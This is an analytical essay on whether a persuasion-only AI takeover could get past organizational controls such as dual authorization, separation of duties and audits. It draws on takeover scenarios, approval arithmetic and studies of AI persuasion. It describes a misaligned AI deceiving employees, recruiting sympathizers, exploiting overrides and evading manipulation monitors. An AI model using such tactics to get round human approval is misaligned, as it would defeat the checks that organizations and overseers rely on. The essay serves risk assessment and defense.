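# Why persuading one person may not move an organization that requires several to agree

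## The claim that persuasion could be enough, and the objection from organizations

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain so much power that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Writers on the subject usually suppose that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In some accounts, it gains power through new weapons or hacking. In others, it starts with no money, machinery or troops and acquires them through talk that changes what people believe or want. A *persuasion-only takeover* is a scenario in which an AI gains decisive power through such talk, without prior money, threats, hacking or force.

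How plausible it is that persuasion could be enough depends partly on how persuasive an AI could become and on how the people it talks to are organized. Companies, governments and armed forces hold most of the world's money, computing power, hardware and weapons, and they rarely let one employee decide alone how to use much of it.

### Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions of the claim

The best-known version of this claim comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers", abilities that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes them as intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control,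 gather support and steer what people do. Bostrom's examples include persuading its keepers to let it out of a sealed computer and persuading states and organizations to adopt a course of action.

Bostrom measures an AI's skill at persuasion against the skills of the people it is trying to influence. This measure leaves out the rules those people work under. The omission matters because he later suggests that one compliant human accomplice would probably be enough to get an AI through its period of secret preparation.

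The idea of the single accomplice appeared earlier in a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. It learns to design proteins, emails its designs to commercial laboratories, and has the products sent to somebody who mixes them as instructed. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones, and after about a week the AI has its own means of acting on the physical world. Only one person has to knowingly do anything odd, someone the AI has "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". Yudkowsky presents this as a route he happened to think of, and expects a faster mind to find a better one.

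Bostrom retells this scenario in his own book, so the two versions are hardly independent. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel found that nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at the same time.

A version of the mail-order story that relies only on persuasion has to drop the payment and the blackmail, which leaves fooling people. Bribes and threats work on people who know that something is wrong, and hacking bypasses people altogether, so each raises different questions about defense. The restriction makes the AI's task harder than it first appears, because laboratories and couriers charge for their work, and Yudkowsky mentions paying extra for faster delivery. If the AI starts with no money, it must also persuade someone to pay the bills.

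Persuasion also plays a fairly small part in this scenario. Deceiving one person is enough because a technical leap turns a small parcel into overwhelming power. A reader who doubts the leap should expect the AI to need far more ordinary resources, most of which organizations control.

The claim is still current. The website TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that combines communication, social engineering (tricking people into granting access or help) and long-range planning. The site's makers say they cannot predict how a takeover would unfold, and claim only that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have certain dangerous capabilities. Goertzel complains that people who have shown a worst case to be possible often go on to discuss it as if they had shown it to be likely. The objection from organizations is about this gap between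 possible and likely. People who raise it accept that an AI might talk somebody into something, but doubt that much would follow.

### The objection, premise by premise

Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal reconstruction of the book's central argument, gives the claim under dispute in one line. A superintelligence in its early stage would have the mental and physical means to bring any resource on earth, people included, under its control. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, had already questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Perhaps, he suggests, a supercomputer will stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. Davis's doubt is hard to test. The objection from organizations is more specific, since it names what would stand between the clever talker and the power:

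1. Persuasion wins over a person. It changes what somebody believes or wants.
2. The resources that matter for a takeover (money, computing power, hardware, armed force) belong mostly to organizations.
3. Organizations release those resources, in the amounts that matter, only when several people agree.
4. So winning over one person rarely yields the resource.

Prisons give the argument some support. *levels of superpersuasion*, a post from the online debate about persuasive AI, points out that prisoners generally cannot talk their way out, although prison security is imperfect. The comparison is limited because it concerns persuaders of human ability, and because guards know from the start that the prisoner talking to them wants to get out, while an office worker who consults a helpful AI assistant every day has no such warning.

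Critics can challenge each line of the argument. Against premise 1, they can say that an AI need not stop at persuading one person. Bostrom's examples already include the persuasion of whole states, and *slightly super persuasion will do* describes a less ambitious way to recruit many people. In that post, the AI serves as a rallying point for people who dislike the way things are, and its followers do coordinated jobs for it, such as improving its capabilities or discrediting its opponents. The most useful recruits would be engineers and security experts, but the post acknowledges that this group seems surprisingly resistant to emotional attachment to AI. Recruits would also have to be in the right place. If a payments office requires two approvals, the AI needs two sympathizers in that office, and it could have a thousand sympathizers at a thousand different employers without having those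 two.

Yudkowsky's scenario conflicts with premise 2, that the important resources belong to organizations, because the things his AI needs are small enough for a private person to order. He also has a general reply to the objection that some step in the story is guarded, which is "If one path is blocked, you choose another". This is a serious reply, because a defender must guard every path and the AI needs only one. But the alternative path must also lead to decisive power and be open to an AI that can only talk. Even the mail-order route depends on an organization, the laboratory, which may screen its orders.

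In his workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano gives a reason to think premise 3, that several people must agree, may stop being true. He considers it possible that a single AI might outmaneuver the humans around it, but thinks it more likely that AI systems will already design and run factories and data centers, manage most investment firms, and do most of the monitoring and law enforcement before anything goes wrong. The parties who must agree would then no longer be people. Christiano holds that AI systems acting together could take over even in the futures he is optimistic about, and that the outcome depends on whether they would want to. His argument does not undermine the objection for organizations that people still run, but it does mean that the objection weakens as organizations hand their approvals to AI systems.

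A critic can also accept all three premises and deny that the conclusion follows, because one well-placed person can get others to agree or help. The followers in *slightly super persuasion will do* try to win the favor of a politician, who could then give orders that other people carry out. A manager who believes something false can pass the belief to the colleague whose approval is supposed to be a second check. Staff can also help without knowing it, as the laboratory technicians do in Yudkowsky's story when they fill what looks like an ordinary order. This step looks like the weakest part of the objection, because premise 3 is about the number of people involved, and the conclusion follows only if those people judge separately.

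### The controls that the objection relies on

A *multi-person control* is any rule that requires more than one person's agreement to release a resource or carry out an act. The simplest kind is *dual authorization*, which requires two authorized people to approve an action before it happens. A tennis club uses it when its bank honors the club's checks only if both the treasurer and the chair have signed.

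*Separation of duties* splits a task so that whoever requests or approves something does not also carry it out or record it. At a cinema, one employee sells the tickets and another tears them at the door, so the seller cannot pocket the cash and wave people through. In an office, one clerk may prepare a payment voucher, a supervisor approve it and a different clerk issue the check. The difference from dual authorization matters for persuasion, because the treasurer and the chair both decide whether the club should pay, while the clerk who issues the check may look only for the supervisor's signature and never ask what the payment is for.

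Some checks are done by people outside the organization. In a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, a supplier or bank checks who a customer is and what the purchase or account is for. For example, a bank asks anyone opening a business account for a passport and a description of the business. The person who judges the answers works for the supplier or bank, so the customer's boss cannot order them to skip the check.

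*Procurement rules* govern how an organization buys things. A school that wants thirty laptops may have to collect three quotes and have someone other than the teacher who requested them choose the seller. An *audit* is a later check of records by someone who did not make them. For example, an outside accountant might compare a charity's bank statements with its receipts at year's end.

A *chain of command* determines whose orders each person follows and whose permission each person needs. For example, a shop assistant may be able to refund $50 alone but need the manager's permission to refund $500. A chain of command belongs on the list with a reservation, because it can concentrate decisions as well as spread them: the manager can also order the assistant to make the refund without asking questions. An *override* is a senior person's power to set a control aside or order others to proceed,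 and most chains of command include one.

### Where the idea comes from

Banks and armed forces used rules of this kind before computer scientists turned them into a general principle. The classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them is "separation of privilege", which they credit to a 1973 observation by R. Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because the owner can put different people, programs or organizations in charge of the keys. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which a weapon fires only if two different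 people both give the correct command.

The word "deception" in that sentence shows that Saltzer and Schroeder meant the second key to protect against an honest keyholder who has been fooled, as well as a dishonest one. In another of their examples, an airline may deny its reservation agents the ability to print passenger lists, so that a request from the police reaches the right level of management. The agent may be honest and the request genuine, but the airline does not want the decision to depend on how convincing the request sounds at the ticket counter.

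The two-key principle is meant to protect against a single deception, but it fails if both keyholders hear and believe the same false story. It therefore supports the objection only where the second keyholder has a separate way of finding out what is true.

Saltzer and Schroeder also acknowledge limits to what any such mechanism can achieve. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, they point out, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that every possible threat had been anticipated. They warn that focusing too narrowly on protection mechanisms can produce false confidence. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point from the attacker's side when he compares his AI's plan to the way an intruder combines several minor flaws in a computer system to gain full control of it.

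The business side of the idea comes mostly from *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney. They observed that most discussion of computer security was about keeping secrets, and that the US Department of Defense had written its criteria for that purpose. A business with assets to control worries more about integrity, meaning that its records are correct and change only in proper ways. Clark and Wilson based their policy on existing practices in commercial data processing, and separation of duties is one of its main parts. If different employees order the goods, record their arrival and authorize the payment, a false purchase requires several of them to conspire.

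The paper soon prompted a three-day workshop in October 1987, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The workshop's sponsors included the National Computer Security Center. Integrity is usually more relevant to takeover than secrecy, because an AI that wants money or hardware needs an organization to *do* something, and a leaked secret is at most a step toward that.

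### Controls that prevent and controls that discover

Dual authorization, KYC checks and procurement rules apply before an act, which can't go ahead until another person agrees, while an audit applies afterward. Separation of duties does some of both, because the second clerk can refuse to issue a check, and records kept by different people won't match if someone has lied.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the second approach "compromise recording". Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, and the next person to use it will notice. That can be good enough when the owner still has time to react. For example, an army that knows its plan has leaked can draw up another. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers rarely used the approach in computers, because a clever intruder can often undo the damage and erase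 the record.

How much discovery helps in a takeover scenario therefore depends on how fast the plan moves and whether anyone can reverse the act. A bank may be able to recall a wrong transfer that it notices the next morning. In Yudkowsky's story the sequence takes about a week, so an annual audit would come far too late. A slower plan, with many purchases and payments spread over months, gives auditors a real chance, because what they find at one step can stop the next.

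### Insiders who believe they are doing right

Saltzer and Schroeder considered deception, but the people who designed most of these controls were thinking mainly of theft and bribery. In those cases the insider knows that the act is wrong, and much of the protection depends on that knowledge. A dishonest clerk who needs a second signature has to forge it or find an accomplice, and each colleague he approaches may report him. He fears the audit and may behave oddly, for example by refusing to take holidays or keeping certain files to himself.

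A person whom an AI has persuaded may be sincere. For example, an engineer might come to believe, wrongly, that the company urgently needs much more computing power. She has no guilt to hide, and audits do not deter her because she expects the auditors to agree with her. She can ask a colleague to approve the purchase without proposing a crime, and he hears a sincere request from someone he trusts. In these respects, the old controls are weaker against her than against a thief.

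In another respect they are stronger. Unlike the thief, who avoids the procedure where he can, the engineer follows it. She fills in the form truthfully as far as she knows, names the real supplier and amount, and answers questions openly. Her colleague therefore has accurate facts about what she wants to buy, but a false account of why. He can catch the error if he checks for himself how much computing power the company already has and who else has asked for more. If he takes the reason from her, his signature adds very little to hers.

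## Counting the people who must agree at one step

Whether persuading that engineer is enough depends on who else has to agree before her company spends anything. An assessor can often work this out from the company's own rules if the question is narrow, such as "Who has to agree before this company wires $5 million to a supplier it has never paid?" The answer is the *approving set*, the smallest group of people whose agreement is enough for one step to go ahead.

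### A $5 million transfer

To find the approving set, an assessor can work in this order:

1. Name the resource, the act that releases it and the amount.
2. List everyone who can request the act, approve it, carry it out, verify it or reverse it later.
3. Mark which consents the rules require together and which are alternatives to one another.
4. Find the smallest group of people who can supply every required consent.
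5. Add anyone outside the organization who can block the act, such as a bank or a regulator.

Take an invented company with the following rules for a $5 million wire transfer.

| Function | Who can do it | Must it happen before the money leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Any of 12 department heads | Yes, one of them |
| Approve | The chief financial officer (CFO) or her deputy | Yes, one of them |
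| Release | Either of two treasury officers, who enter the payment in the bank's system | Yes, one of them |
| Call-back | A bank employee, who phones whoever approved the payment | Yes |
| Check the books | An accountant, the next morning | No |
| Reverse | Nobody at the company | No |

Seventeen employees have some part in the payment, but only three of them must approve it (a department head, the CFO or her deputy, and a treasury officer), along with one person at the bank. The accountant isn't counted because she acts after the money has gone.

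The company probably can't take the $5 million back, so her discovery is unlikely to work even as a late veto. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for examiners at the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, as immediate, final and irrevocable. The company can ask the recipient to return the money, but the recipient may refuse.

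The bank employee can stop the payment, but her call-back checks only whether the order really came from the customer. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit had to decide who should bear the loss from a fraudulent wire. The law it applied treats call-backs as one of the security procedures for verifying that an order is the customer's. The court rejected the argument that a bank must also have a person review every order for irregularities. A call-back is therefore useful against an impostor but adds little protection against persuasion, because a CFO who has sincerely approved a foolish payment will confirm it. The bank stays on the list because it has other checks that might catch the transfer, including limits on destination countries and software that flags unusual activity.

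### Steps, roles and people

The six functions in the table don't necessarily require six people, because one person may perform more than one. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, shows this with Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, which in full has four steps because someone must also match the invoice to the order. A sensible policy might let one person do two of the steps, as long as the task needs at least three people and nobody both orders the goods and authorizes payment for them.

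Their formal version of the rule is close to the approving set. A policy that requires k people holds if no group of k − 1 users together has all the permissions the task needs. In the invented company, k is 3 as long as no two employees can together request, approve and release a payment. If the CFO may also file requests, she and one treasury officer are enough, and k falls to 2 even though the organization chart is unchanged.

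Most companies enforce such policies indirectly, through software that assigns permissions to roles and forbids anyone to hold certain roles together. Li and colleagues point out that these restrictions can fail to enforce the policy. If one role has every permission, for example, no rule about combining roles will help. They also prove that checking whether a set of restrictions guarantees the required number of people is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Standard solvers can usually do the check in practice, and an assessor can count by hand for one payment, but a large company may not know how many people must agree.

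A count of the people who must agree can also be wrong if permissions change between steps. In another of their examples, an employee named Bob orders some goods, then loses his permission to place orders and gains permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order. Checking permissions on any single day would not have revealed the problem, because he never held both at once.

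Bank examiners following the FDIC guide look for similar problems. They consider whether the staff who set up user accounts can also send money, and whether anyone authorized to send wires has more than one set of login details. In either case, one person might be able to give two consents that the system counts as coming from different people.

### The arithmetic of one step

Suppose the AI has to persuade k people, and each agrees with probability p, independently of the others. The step then succeeds with probability p^k. If p is 0.3, the chance is 0.3 with one person, 0.09 with two and 0.027 with three. These numbers make the objection from organizations look strong, but they depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the approvers share a source of error, the formula understates the risk.

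When any one of n people can act alone, adding people raises the chance of action instead of lowering it. If each person agrees independently with probability p, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten people and p = 0.1, that chance is 0.65. A company that lets any of ten managers send money alone is therefore far easier to persuade than one that lets only a single manager do so.

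*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to groups of well-meaning people. Each person wants to act only if the action would do good, but judges its value with some random error. A harmful action goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value enough to think it would do good. In one illustration, the chance that somebody proceeds with a moderately harmful project reaches about half with only four people. This model fits the sincere engineer better than most writing on fraud does, because nobody in the group is dishonest. Her case may be worse, because the errors in the model fall in both directions, while an AI would push everyone's estimate the same way.

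Calculating the chance of success in a real organization requires combining the two formulas. In the invented company, the AI needs one of 12 department heads, one of two approvers and one of two treasury officers. Suppose again that each person agrees with probability 0.3, and that the bank confirms any order the company really sent. The chance of finding a willing department head is 1 − 0.7^12, or about 0.99. The chance is 1 − 0.7^2, or 0.51, for an approver and the same for a treasury officer. The product of the three is about 0.26. The approving set still has three employees, but the chance of success is nearly ten times the 0.027 that the simple formula gives.

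That calculation favors the AI because it assumes the AI can try a second person after the first refuses, although someone who refuses may also report the attempt. Still, it shows why an assessor needs to know both how many people must approve and how many could fill each of those places.

### Common counting mistakes

Some people whose signatures are required don't judge the request themselves. If the treasury officers release anything that carries the CFO's approval, they belong in the approving set, since the money can't leave without one of them, but their probability of agreeing is close to 1. With a single candidate for each place and p at 0.3 for the other two, the chance that all three agree is about 0.09. Mistakenly setting p at 0.3 for the treasury officer as well would give 0.027. The assessor should ask what each person looks at before signing and when they last refused.

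People also forget overrides, each of which lets another, often smaller, group approve the step. If the chief executive can order a treasury officer to pay without the usual approval, those two are enough to make the payment. If the officer obeys every such order, only the chief executive exercises judgment.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. It reports a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, of investigators who had worked on cases of fraud by people inside organizations. The investigators named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, second only to a lack of controls, at 33%. Overrides were the main weakness as often in frauds by ordinary employees as in those by owners and executives, at 20% for each group. All of these frauds got past the controls and were discovered later,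 so the figures don't show how often an attempted override fails.

Delegated authority is easier to miss, because it may appear only in an email or a holiday rota. The CFO's deputy is in the table, but the CFO may also have let a regional director approve payments while she travels. The approving set would still be three, but the number of possible approvers at that stage would rise from two to three, raising the chance there from 0.51 to 0.66. Delegation usually has a dollar limit, so the count also depends on the amount. The FDIC's examiners compare the limits in the payment system with those in the bank's policy, and check that the list of users includes nobody who has left. An assessor who reads only the policy may miscount the people who can actually approve a payment.

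### The price of stricter approval

If three approvers are so much safer than one, a company could require six. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; journal version 1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz explained what it would lose. They assume that everyone who judges proposals makes mistakes, rejecting some good ones and accepting some bad ones. They then ask how the arrangement of the judges affects the mistakes of the whole organization.

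They compare two arrangements. In a "hierarchy", a proposal goes to a second judge only if the first accepts it, and it proceeds only if both accept. In a "polyarchy", a proposal that the first judge rejects goes to the second, so one acceptance is enough. An everyday hierarchy is partly a polyarchy if the boss can approve a proposal that a subordinate has rejected.

If each judge accepts a given proposal with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The difference, 2p(1 − p), is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts more good proposals and more bad ones.

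An assessor may have to restate the rules in a company's manual to tell which arrangement the company has. If silence counts as consent, a payment that goes ahead unless either of two managers objects needs the consent of both, while a payment that stops only if both object needs the consent of just one. Sah and Stiglitz show that these veto rules are equivalent to the hierarchy and the polyarchy respectively, as long as the judges can tell each other at no cost what they have rejected.

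Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their model to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) describes the extended model as covering any number of judges and any required number of approvals. The table below applies the model to invented figures to illustrate a general pattern. Each judge accepts a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

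| Rule | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| All of three | 51% | 3% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% |

Requiring all three judges to agree rejects nearly every bad proposal, but also almost half of the good ones. Requiring two of the three rejects more bad proposals and accepts more good ones than relying on a single judge. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) credits later work by Christensen and Knudsen with the general point that intermediate forms can achieve trade-offs that neither pure form can, though they require consulting more people.

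How many approvals a company should require depends on the share of good proposals it expects. Suppose it receives 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are good. A single judge would accept 720 good ones and 30 bad ones. Requiring a second approval would reduce these to 576 good ones and 9 bad ones. The company would avoid 21 bad proposals but lose 144 good ones, so the second approval is worthwhile only if a bad proposal costs at least about seven times what a good one earns, even before counting the second judge's time.

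This seems to me the best explanation of why organizations relax their controls, and it doesn't require anyone to be careless.

 

A second signature causes delays that staff notice every week, but most requests are honest, so the fraud or blunder it would have stopped may never come. A company also sets its controls according to its own losses, and finance departments don't budget for harm to outsiders, who would bear nearly all of it if a payment helped an AI toward a takeover.

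In Sah and Stiglitz's model, judges who choose their own standards choose laxer ones in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, because the first judge knows that somebody will recheck her decision and the second knows that somebody has already filtered the proposals. This response is rational, but it means that p can rise as k rises. If adding a second judge leads each to accept 40% of bad proposals instead of 30%, the pair will accept 16% of them, which is fewer than the 30% a single judge would accept but more than the 9% the simple formula predicts.

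In the Choice Escrow case, a small firm made this trade. Choice, a Missouri company that held money for people buying and selling property, was offered dual authorization for its wires, which its bank called "dual control". It declined and signed a waiver. In November 2009 it asked the bank about limiting foreign wires, and the bank recommended dual control again. A director replied that one employee was often alone in the office, and that the system would be very hard to use "unless we all shared pass words". Choice had also declined a daily limit on transfers, so either of two employees could send any amount in the account without anyone else at the company approving it.

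In March 2010 a thief used a virus to take over an employee's login and sent $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. The Eighth Circuit held that Choice had to bear the loss. Because this was hacking, it is no evidence of how easily the two employees could be persuaded, but the firm's reason for requiring only one person's approval would apply to any small office.

NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, a guide from the US regulator of credit unions, suggests that a credit union with few staff can ask a board member to approve wires. Many small firms lack a comparable arrangement. In the ACFE survey, 41% of the victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees had management review, compared with 79% of the larger ones.

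### One organization or a thousand

An AI that fails to persuade one company can try the next. Suppose every company requires three approvers, and each approver independently agrees with probability 0.1. A single attempt succeeds one time in 1,000, so the controls look excellent to each company. But over 1,000 companies, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63.

The true figure could be higher, because companies differ and those with the weakest checks affect it far more than the average company does. If ten of the thousand let one person act alone, the AI has a 0.65 chance of succeeding at one or more of those ten, and its chance across all thousand rises to about 0.87.

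This arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's reply that an AI which finds one path blocked will choose another. But it gives the chance that at least one organization yields, and a takeover plan usually needs particular things in particular amounts. Money is the best case for the AI, since $5 million is worth the same whichever company sends it. But if each company requires three approvals, a thousand attempts bring in one payment on average. Raising $5 billion that way would take about a million attempts, each on a company with $5 million to send, and nearly all of them would be refused.

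When only a few organizations hold a resource, having many other organizations to target does not help. If only three suppliers can provide a component and each has the same controls, the chance that at least one yields is about three in 1,000. If the plan needs one specific organization, the chance is still one in 1,000, and if it needs two specific organizations that decide independently, the chance is one in a million.

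## How likely each person is to agree, and whether a second person adds a real check

The chance that three approvers all agree is one in 1,000 only if each agrees one time in ten and their mistakes are independent. Both conditions are assumptions, and the evidence about them comes mostly from political chats, charity appeals, quizzes and hospital wards, so an assessor has to be careful when applying it to finance departments.

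The probability p also covers several kinds of agreement. An engineer might become convinced that her company needs more computing power, which is a change of opinion. She might sign a purchase order, which is an action her job allows. Or she might sign it without the three quotes the company requires, which is a breach of procedure. Researchers have measured in great detail how well AI changes opinions, and in some detail how well it prompts small actions, but they have done little to measure how well it gets people to breach procedure.

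### How far AI moves opinions

In the largest experiment so far, 76,977 UK adults each chatted with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one side of one of 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. A month after the chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

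Knowing about the person helped the models little in these chats, though takeover stories often give the AI intimate knowledge of its target. Telling a model about the person's views and background increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

A shift of 12 points is more worrying because AI models moved opinions more than skilled human persuaders did in a direct comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI models by about 14. When the researchers estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders separately, none exceeded the AI average. Among people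 who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

That 48% may be a poor value for p, because these people gave up nothing by changing their answer and nobody then asked them to act on it.

In these contests, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, at least against debaters who had since had more coaching. This is one of the more useful findings for defenders because organizations have some control over how quickly their staff receive and act on arguments.

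The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading gives little protection when someone approves a payment the same afternoon they are persuaded. It should help more against a plan that needs the same people to keep agreeing for months, unless they continue talking to the AI. Whether repeated conversations sustain the effect is still unknown.

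### From opinions to actions

A few researchers have measured what people do after chatting with an AI. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to use their names and email addresses to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament. Chatting with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

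The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. An assessor therefore can't convert an opinion result into a value for p. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't support the cause, but won signatures mainly from people who already did.

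If that pattern holds at work, the easiest person to recruit is someone who already partly wants to do what is asked. An engineer who has always thought her team needed more computing power would be easier to recruit than the finance officer who has to fund it. That would make p higher for the person who makes a request than for the people who approve it, and a single average for the whole approving set would hide the difference.

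Attempts to persuade people to give money have had mixed results. In the last of the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the professionals raised it by about 7 pence.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a narrower effect. It recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements, while others read cards that also favored one side. The chats changed beliefs in all three areas, but they significantly increased people's willingness to commit money only in the investment task, where a bonus of about £1 was at stake. Results in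 India differed from those in the UK and US on nearly every measure, so a value of p estimated in one country may not hold in another.

In the policy chats from the same experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't, but this made it no more effective. A monitor that looks only for manipulative language could therefore miss much of the persuasion that works.

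All of these were single conversations with a stranger, whereas an office assistant talks to the same employee every day. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams in which conversations continued over seven days, people complied with a request from an AI agent 46% of the time and with one from a human operator 18% of the time. People looking for companionship are a poor model for treasury staff, but the result is a reason not to treat the effect of a nine-minute chat as the upper limit on persuasion.

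### Acting against one's own interest

An employee who approves an improper purchase may lose her job, so it matters whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at such persuasion. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They also criticize earlier tests in which people lost nothing by agreeing, or lost a £20 bonus that went to charity, since people often give to charity anyway.

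The reasoning behind this prediction has held up worse than the prediction itself. If trained humans were near the limit of persuasive ability, the AI models shouldn't have beaten world-champion debaters by several points. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that machine speed is irrelevant in most fields, but speed seems to account for most of the AI's advantage in those debates. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, had already predicted that the forecasts about persuasion would prove false.

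But the prediction is specifically about self-interest, and the experiments above haven't tested that with serious stakes. Although the fundraising contest used trained professionals and real money, the sum was only £1 and went to a charity, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint applies to it too.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Most had a chat partner, human or AI, who argued for an answer that was sometimes wrong, and the quiz takers knew their partner might be unhelpful. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35.4% of the time when the persuader was a human who earned a bonus for succeeding.

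Those percentages overstate the effect, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. Claude's misleading arguments raised the error rate by about 15 points, and the human persuaders' raised it by about 8. Claude also became less effective at misleading people as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points per question, apparently because participants noticed that it was unreliable. The human persuaders were ordinary members of an online panel, so the results don't establish how trained persuaders would do.

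The quiz takers lost money unintentionally, because they believed bad advice and followed it. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about people who know what they are giving up, but a persuasion-only takeover mostly needs people who don't, like the engineer who sincerely thinks she is helping her employer. Her self-interest will protect her only if she can find out that the advice is bad before she acts on it.

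### What a small group of experts expects

Nobody has run these experiments on staff who control important resources, so the most direct estimates are guesses. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers who had worked on loss of control over AI or related subjects such as cybersecurity. The respondents read five imagined cases in which someone at an AI company faces a decision that could weaken human control, then estimated how much more likely a harmful decision becomes if that person has access to a scheming AI instead of an honest one.

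The average answer was a rise of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. Individual answers ranged from under 5 points to over 30, the lowest and highest options on the form. Only a few of the eight respondents had worked on AI persuasion.

The written explanations are more useful than the average. In one case, a respondent put the rise below 5 points because they expected other AI systems to catch the problem anyway. Respondents who gave a case a low rating for realism also tended to cite barriers, such as the difficulty of keeping up a deception for weeks across many separate conversations. Levy and colleagues noticed that people who gave high answers seemed to assume the AI had got past such barriers, and then judged how persuasive it would be.

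So the two groups were partly answering different questions. The high answers are closer to p, one person's chance of being won over, while the low answers are closer to the chance that the whole step succeeds in an organization with working controls. An assessor who takes a low answer as p and then multiplies it by the effect of the organization's controls counts those controls twice. Respondents also estimated a *rise* in probability, so p would be higher than their answers by the rate at which people make the same bad decision with an honest assistant.

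It seems wiser to calculate with several values of p, the probability that each person agrees, than to defend one. With three independent approvers, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 makes success 125 times as likely, and the experiments don't rule out either value for a request that looks like ordinary business.

### When approvers share an error

An organization can make up for uncertainty about p by adding approvers only if they judge separately.

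Suppose that with probability c all of them share one judgment, perhaps because they heard the same story from the same source. They then agree or refuse together, and the chance that they agree is p however many of them there are. With probability 1 − c they judge separately, and the chance that all k agree is p^k. The step succeeds with probability

c·p + (1 − c)·p^k

If p is 0.3, k is 3 and c is 0.3, the two parts are 0.09 and about 0.019, which add up to 0.109. With fully independent approvers the total would be 0.027, so a fairly modest tendency to share errors makes the step about four times as likely to succeed.

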